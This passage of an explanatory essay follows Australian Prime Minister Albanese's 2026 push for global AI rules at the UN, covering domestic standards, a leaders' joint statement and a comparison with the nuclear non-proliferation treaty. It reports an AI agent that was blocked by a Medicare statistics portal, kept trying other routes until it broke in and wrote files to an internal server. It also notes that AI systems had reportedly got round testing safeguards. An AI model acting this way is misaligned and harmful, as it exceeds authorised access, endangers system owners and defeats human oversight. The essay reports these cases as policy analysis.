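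Governments can accept the risk and still disagree about who should regulate AI. The Panel looked at practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, all of which a national government could require by itself. The argument for international rules depends more on the Panel's finding that a local failure could spread across borders.

Wong told the Council that AI in nuclear weapons and unmanned systems "challenges the future of humanity", so she evidently did not regard such talk as an obstacle to progress. But she was describing what could happen if people gave AI power over weapons. She did not mention Bengio's fear that people could lose control of a capable system even if nobody had armed it. Australia had contributed to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs. Bronwyn Fox represented Australia on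 the expert advisory panel, according to the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2025*. Sending an expert shows some interest in the question but does not commit the government to the findings.

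## Albanese's own call for global rules in September 2026

Albanese's calls for AI guardrails at the UN date from his second visit, in September 2026. A year earlier he had told reporters only that everyone was grappling with AI's impact. In 2026 he signed a joint statement on frontier AI, asked the United States and China to cooperate, and discussed AI by name in his national statement. His government had also promised AI laws at home but had not yet introduced them in Parliament.

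### Policy at home

In September 2024 Ed Husic, then industry minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. They would have legally required companies that develop or use such AI to take steps such as testing and human oversight. The government did not adopt them in its National AI Plan of December 2025 and chose to rely on existing laws and regulators.

Albanese announced a change of approach on 15 July 2026, in a speech at the University of Sydney. In *AI in Australia's interests* (2026), he said the government's response had until then been "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". He promised mandatory Australian Standards for AI, with a bill early in 2027. That day he also set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the work.

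Most of the detail concerned data centres and copyright. Companies building large data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and put in at least as much energy as they took out. AI companies could not train their models on Australian books, music, art or news unless the artist controlled the use and the price. The Albanese Government's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026), the media release accompanying the speech, describes the result as a framework for "large data centres and AI training" and leaves consumer safety for a later announcement.

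These rules would do little about how frontier models behave. A data centre could return all the electricity it used and still run a model that breaks into websites. Albanese argued that Australia could set the terms because AI needs land, energy and computing power. That gives Australia some leverage over companies that want to build there, but much less over those that train their models elsewhere.

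He also said no government could "press pause" on AI, and that his own would not want to. But he wished the world had acted on social media a decade earlier, and thought there was still time to avoid the same mistake with AI.

The New Daily's *PM outlines standards for AI, data centres in major speech* reports that Allegra Spender, an independent MP, wished the government had acted on AI earlier. Husic, by then a Labor backbencher, was glad it was acting on AI's risks but said it had responded faster to dangerous strawberries, referring to a 2018 scare about needles in fruit. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, objected that an Office of AI would only add bureaucracy, and thought the first priority should be getting Australia the best AI for cyber defence.

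Albanese often said that AI companies needed a "social licence", meaning public acceptance. In a television interview on the day of the speech, transcribed by PM Transcripts, the host told him that Husic found the term almost meaningless for such a powerful technology. Albanese replied that companies wanted a social licence and that the government was regulating as well.

One objection is that Australia sought standards abroad before it had any at home, and this is right about the timing. Wong asked states to set rules together in September 2025, and three months later her government decided not to adopt the mandatory guardrails. When Albanese returned to New York, the government had promised Australian standards but not yet introduced them.

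However, national and international rules serve different purposes. Australia could require tests before a company sells a model to Australians, but it would struggle to control what the company does with that model in an overseas laboratory. The objection is stronger where Australia could have acted alone, for instance by requiring AI companies that do business there to report serious incidents promptly.

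The government had made more progress on social media. Its draft law for a digital duty of care would let Australians opt out of algorithmic feeds, according to Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026). In New York a year earlier, a reporter had asked Albanese about such an opt-out.

### The appeal to the United States and China

Albanese began with the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, telling the ABC's *Insiders* on the weekend before the General Assembly's high-level week that "they're the big two giants here and so we want to see cooperation". Business Standard's *Australian PM Albanese urges world to act for humanity in AI race* (2026), a Bloomberg report, also quotes him as saying that Trump would act in American interests but that everyone needed to act "in the interests of humanity". Chinese President Xi Jinping was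 due to meet Trump in Washington that Thursday.

Information Age reported that Albanese wanted Washington and Beijing to accept a global agreement like the one against the spread of nuclear weapons, so that humans "remain in control" of AI. It quotes only those three words from him on the pact, so it is hard to know how exact he meant the comparison to be.

On Sunday 20 September, Albanese told reporters in New York that AI needed "appropriate safeguards" and that he would argue for them with Trump in private as well as in public. The headline of The Queenslander's *Albanese to advocate AI slowdown calls to Trump at UN* (2026) describes this as support for a slowdown, which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for. However, the article quotes Albanese asking only for safeguards.

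### The joint statement

The leaders' joint statement came out on Monday 21 September. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, initiated it, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories, including Albanese and the leaders of Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission. None of the signatories leads a permanent member of the Security Council.

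The signatories warned that capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

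This went well beyond Wong's speech of 2025. But it is unclear who would make the testing mandatory. The leaders addressed that request to companies, which could change any protocols they wrote themselves. The leaders did not commit to passing testing laws, and "explore creating" does not oblige any government to create anything.

They also did not ask anyone to slow down. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, wanted more. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed that week's calls but thought the situation required practical solutions. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, Brakel (2026) responded to the joint statement by asking for immediate limits on using AI to build its own successors.

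Albanese linked the subject to Australia's campaign for a Security Council seat in 2029-30. The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026) reports that he was using Australia's work on AI risks and its social media age limit in his pitch to other countries. Australia and Finland were not competing with each other, because they were the only candidates for the two seats open to their group.

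### Biological weapons and loss of control

On Tuesday 22 September Albanese spoke to a UN coalition on protecting children in the age of AI. At a similar event a year earlier, he had talked about algorithms and deepfakes. AAP News' *'Wait and see': PM unfazed by Trump call to let AI rip* quotes him as saying that AI's potential risks ranged from the exploitation of children to biological weapons "or even the loss of control of AI systems themselves", and that "these risks will increasingly cross borders".

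That last remark is his best argument for global rules. A country can protect its children from some harms with its own laws, as Australia was trying to do, but those laws cannot protect it from a disease that someone in another country makes with the help of AI. Albanese did not say how likely he thought this was, but he had now publicly acknowledged a risk that the American delegate had dismissed in 2025 as an ideological fixation.

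### The Medicare breach

The next day, 23 September, Albanese announced at a press conference in New York that an AI agent had broken into an Australian government website. The transcript published by PM Transcripts is dated 24 September, the date in Australia.

On 18 June OpenAI's research team had used an internal model to research public spending on medicine. The model looked for data on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site repeatedly blocked it, but it tried other routes until it got in, then opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Albanese said it "didn't accept no for an answer". Investigators did not believe it had reached anyone's personal information, but were still checking whether it had affected other government systems.

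OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September, 84 days later, when it sent an email to a public mailbox. The agency that runs the portal alerted Australia's cyber security centre on 15 September, and Albanese and his office learned of the breach that weekend. He called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to complain about the delay and the email. The government took another 13 days to tell the public, and Albanese said it had needed to establish the facts first.

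Albanese set up a taskforce, led by his department, to review the breach and consider changes to the law. He also sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, which could be hard to determine because computer crime laws usually require that a person meant to break in, and OpenAI's researchers had apparently only wanted some figures.

Albanese used the breach to argue that Australia needed "guardrails to protect our way of life", then cited the planned legal standards he had announced in July. The breach is good evidence that a company can lose control of an agent doing a harmless task, but weaker evidence for those standards, since rules on power, water and copyright would not have kept the agent out.

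The leaders' request for shared incident reports fits the case much better, because with them Australia could have started investigating in June. Testing before deployment would have come too late if "deployment" meant only public release, because OpenAI was using this model internally.

### The national statement

Albanese gave Australia's national statement on Thursday 24 September 2026. In 2025 his closest reference to AI had been a line about autocracies using new technology. This time he said that AI was developing at a "furious pace" and must be discussed. The Queenslander's *‘Only do it together’: PM’s call to arms to UN leaders* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We can't ignore AI or prevent it."

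Albanese told the Assembly that the Medicare breach was unacceptable and was why Australia had been leading the way on AI standards. The breach cannot literally have been the reason, because he announced the standards in July and his government first heard about the breach in September. At the press conference he had more carefully called it an illustration of why Australia needed standards.

In 2025 he had argued against leaving the UN to the great powers. He now added that its mission could not be "sub-contracted to the world's richest companies" and that technology must not set its course. *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law* (Global Issues, 2026) reports general appeals in the speech to cooperate on AI, but no proposal for a treaty or an institution. The joint statement he had signed on Monday remained his most specific request.

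### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, allows five countries to have nuclear weapons but requires them to pursue negotiations on disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire the weapons, and in return may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that these countries don't divert material from power stations to bombs.

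Inspectors can do this because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. An inspector takes the amount a plant held at the start of the year, adds what arrived, subtracts what left and compares the result with what is there. Someone then has to explain a shortfall of 8 kilograms.

Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, since inspectors could find and count them. But a finished model is a file that can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. Stealing a copy leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. The thief would still need chips to run the copy, but far fewer than it took to train the model.

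A model's danger is also harder to measure than uranium's. Most nuclear power stations use uranium with 3 to 5 per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons-grade uranium has about 90 per cent, so inspectors can tell them apart by testing a sample. AI has no equivalent test, and a model's knowledge of biology might help one person make a vaccine and another make a weapon. The leaders' idea of capability thresholds depends on reliable tests, yet they warned that AI systems had circumvented testing safeguards, which nuclear material cannot do.

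People in the industry seem to agree that the methods need work. Fortune (2026) reported in July that staff from rival AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools to "pace" AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

The politics also differ, because the non-proliferation treaty mainly restrains countries that do not have the bomb, whereas Albanese wanted the two leaders in AI to accept rules themselves. His proposal is closer to the agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missiles. Copying the 1968 treaty exactly would let America and China keep frontier AI and stop Australia from building it. Albanese presumably did not want that, since he had said in July that Australia should design and make AI. African governments, which already feared exclusion, would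 have even more reason to object.

The treaty's history is still encouraging in one respect. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked out much of the text together because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do, though the treaty is not the only reason. The United States and China might likewise agree to keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists, even if they couldn't agree to limit their own.

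### Trump, Macron and the response in Australia

In his speech to the Assembly on 22 September, Trump said his government was wholly opposed to putting AI under what he called a "globalist scheme". According to People's Daily Online's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), he added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," but said his government would watch the technology closely. He also wanted to rename it "super intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake.

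"Globalist scheme" is a strong term for a request to explore creating an institution. Before the speech, Trump had made a more serious argument, that America would lose ground to China if it limited AI. This is a good reason not to slow down alone, but unless China could cheat undetected, it is a weaker reason to refuse an agreement that binds both countries, which Albanese had asked for.

Albanese stood by his position without criticising Trump. AAP News quotes him as telling reporters that "we have put forward a strong position" and that it was good that AI was on the agenda for Trump and Xi. He said he would "wait and see" what came of their meeting. His response was polite and probably realistic, because the other signatories could do little about American and Chinese models without the two governments that regulate their makers.

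Emmanuel Macron, the French president, supported acting early. Like Albanese, he compared AI with social media, saying governments did not want to repeat the mistakes they had made there. He told the Assembly that countries must be able to audit AI models themselves and not depend on a few private companies. But he also said France intended to take part in the race to build frontier AI, and he was not among the first signatories of the joint statement.

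In Australia, AAP's reports presented Albanese mainly as Trump's opponent on AI. The reporters travelling with him were more sceptical about the Medicare announcement. One asked whether he had delayed it so that he could speak to Altman first, or because it might strengthen his argument while the United States and China were rejecting limits. Albanese denied it. The timing did help him, but the dates he gave are also consistent with the government taking two weeks to understand an email.

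### What followed by December

The leaders soon got some of what they had asked for, in voluntary form. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that Finland and other governments, along with researchers and large AI companies, pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

Australia's main commitment was still the promised law. The Queenslander reported in September that the bill would come later in 2026, but Albanese's timetable in July had been early 2027. Meanwhile, the government had created the Office of AI, an AI Safety Institute and the Medicare taskforce, and Parliament had set up a joint committee on AI.

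In the United States, Trump signed an executive order on 29 September telling federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The same day, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with him. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Outside audits resemble the independent evaluation that Albanese and the other leaders had asked companies to accept, but Trump arranged them without an international body.
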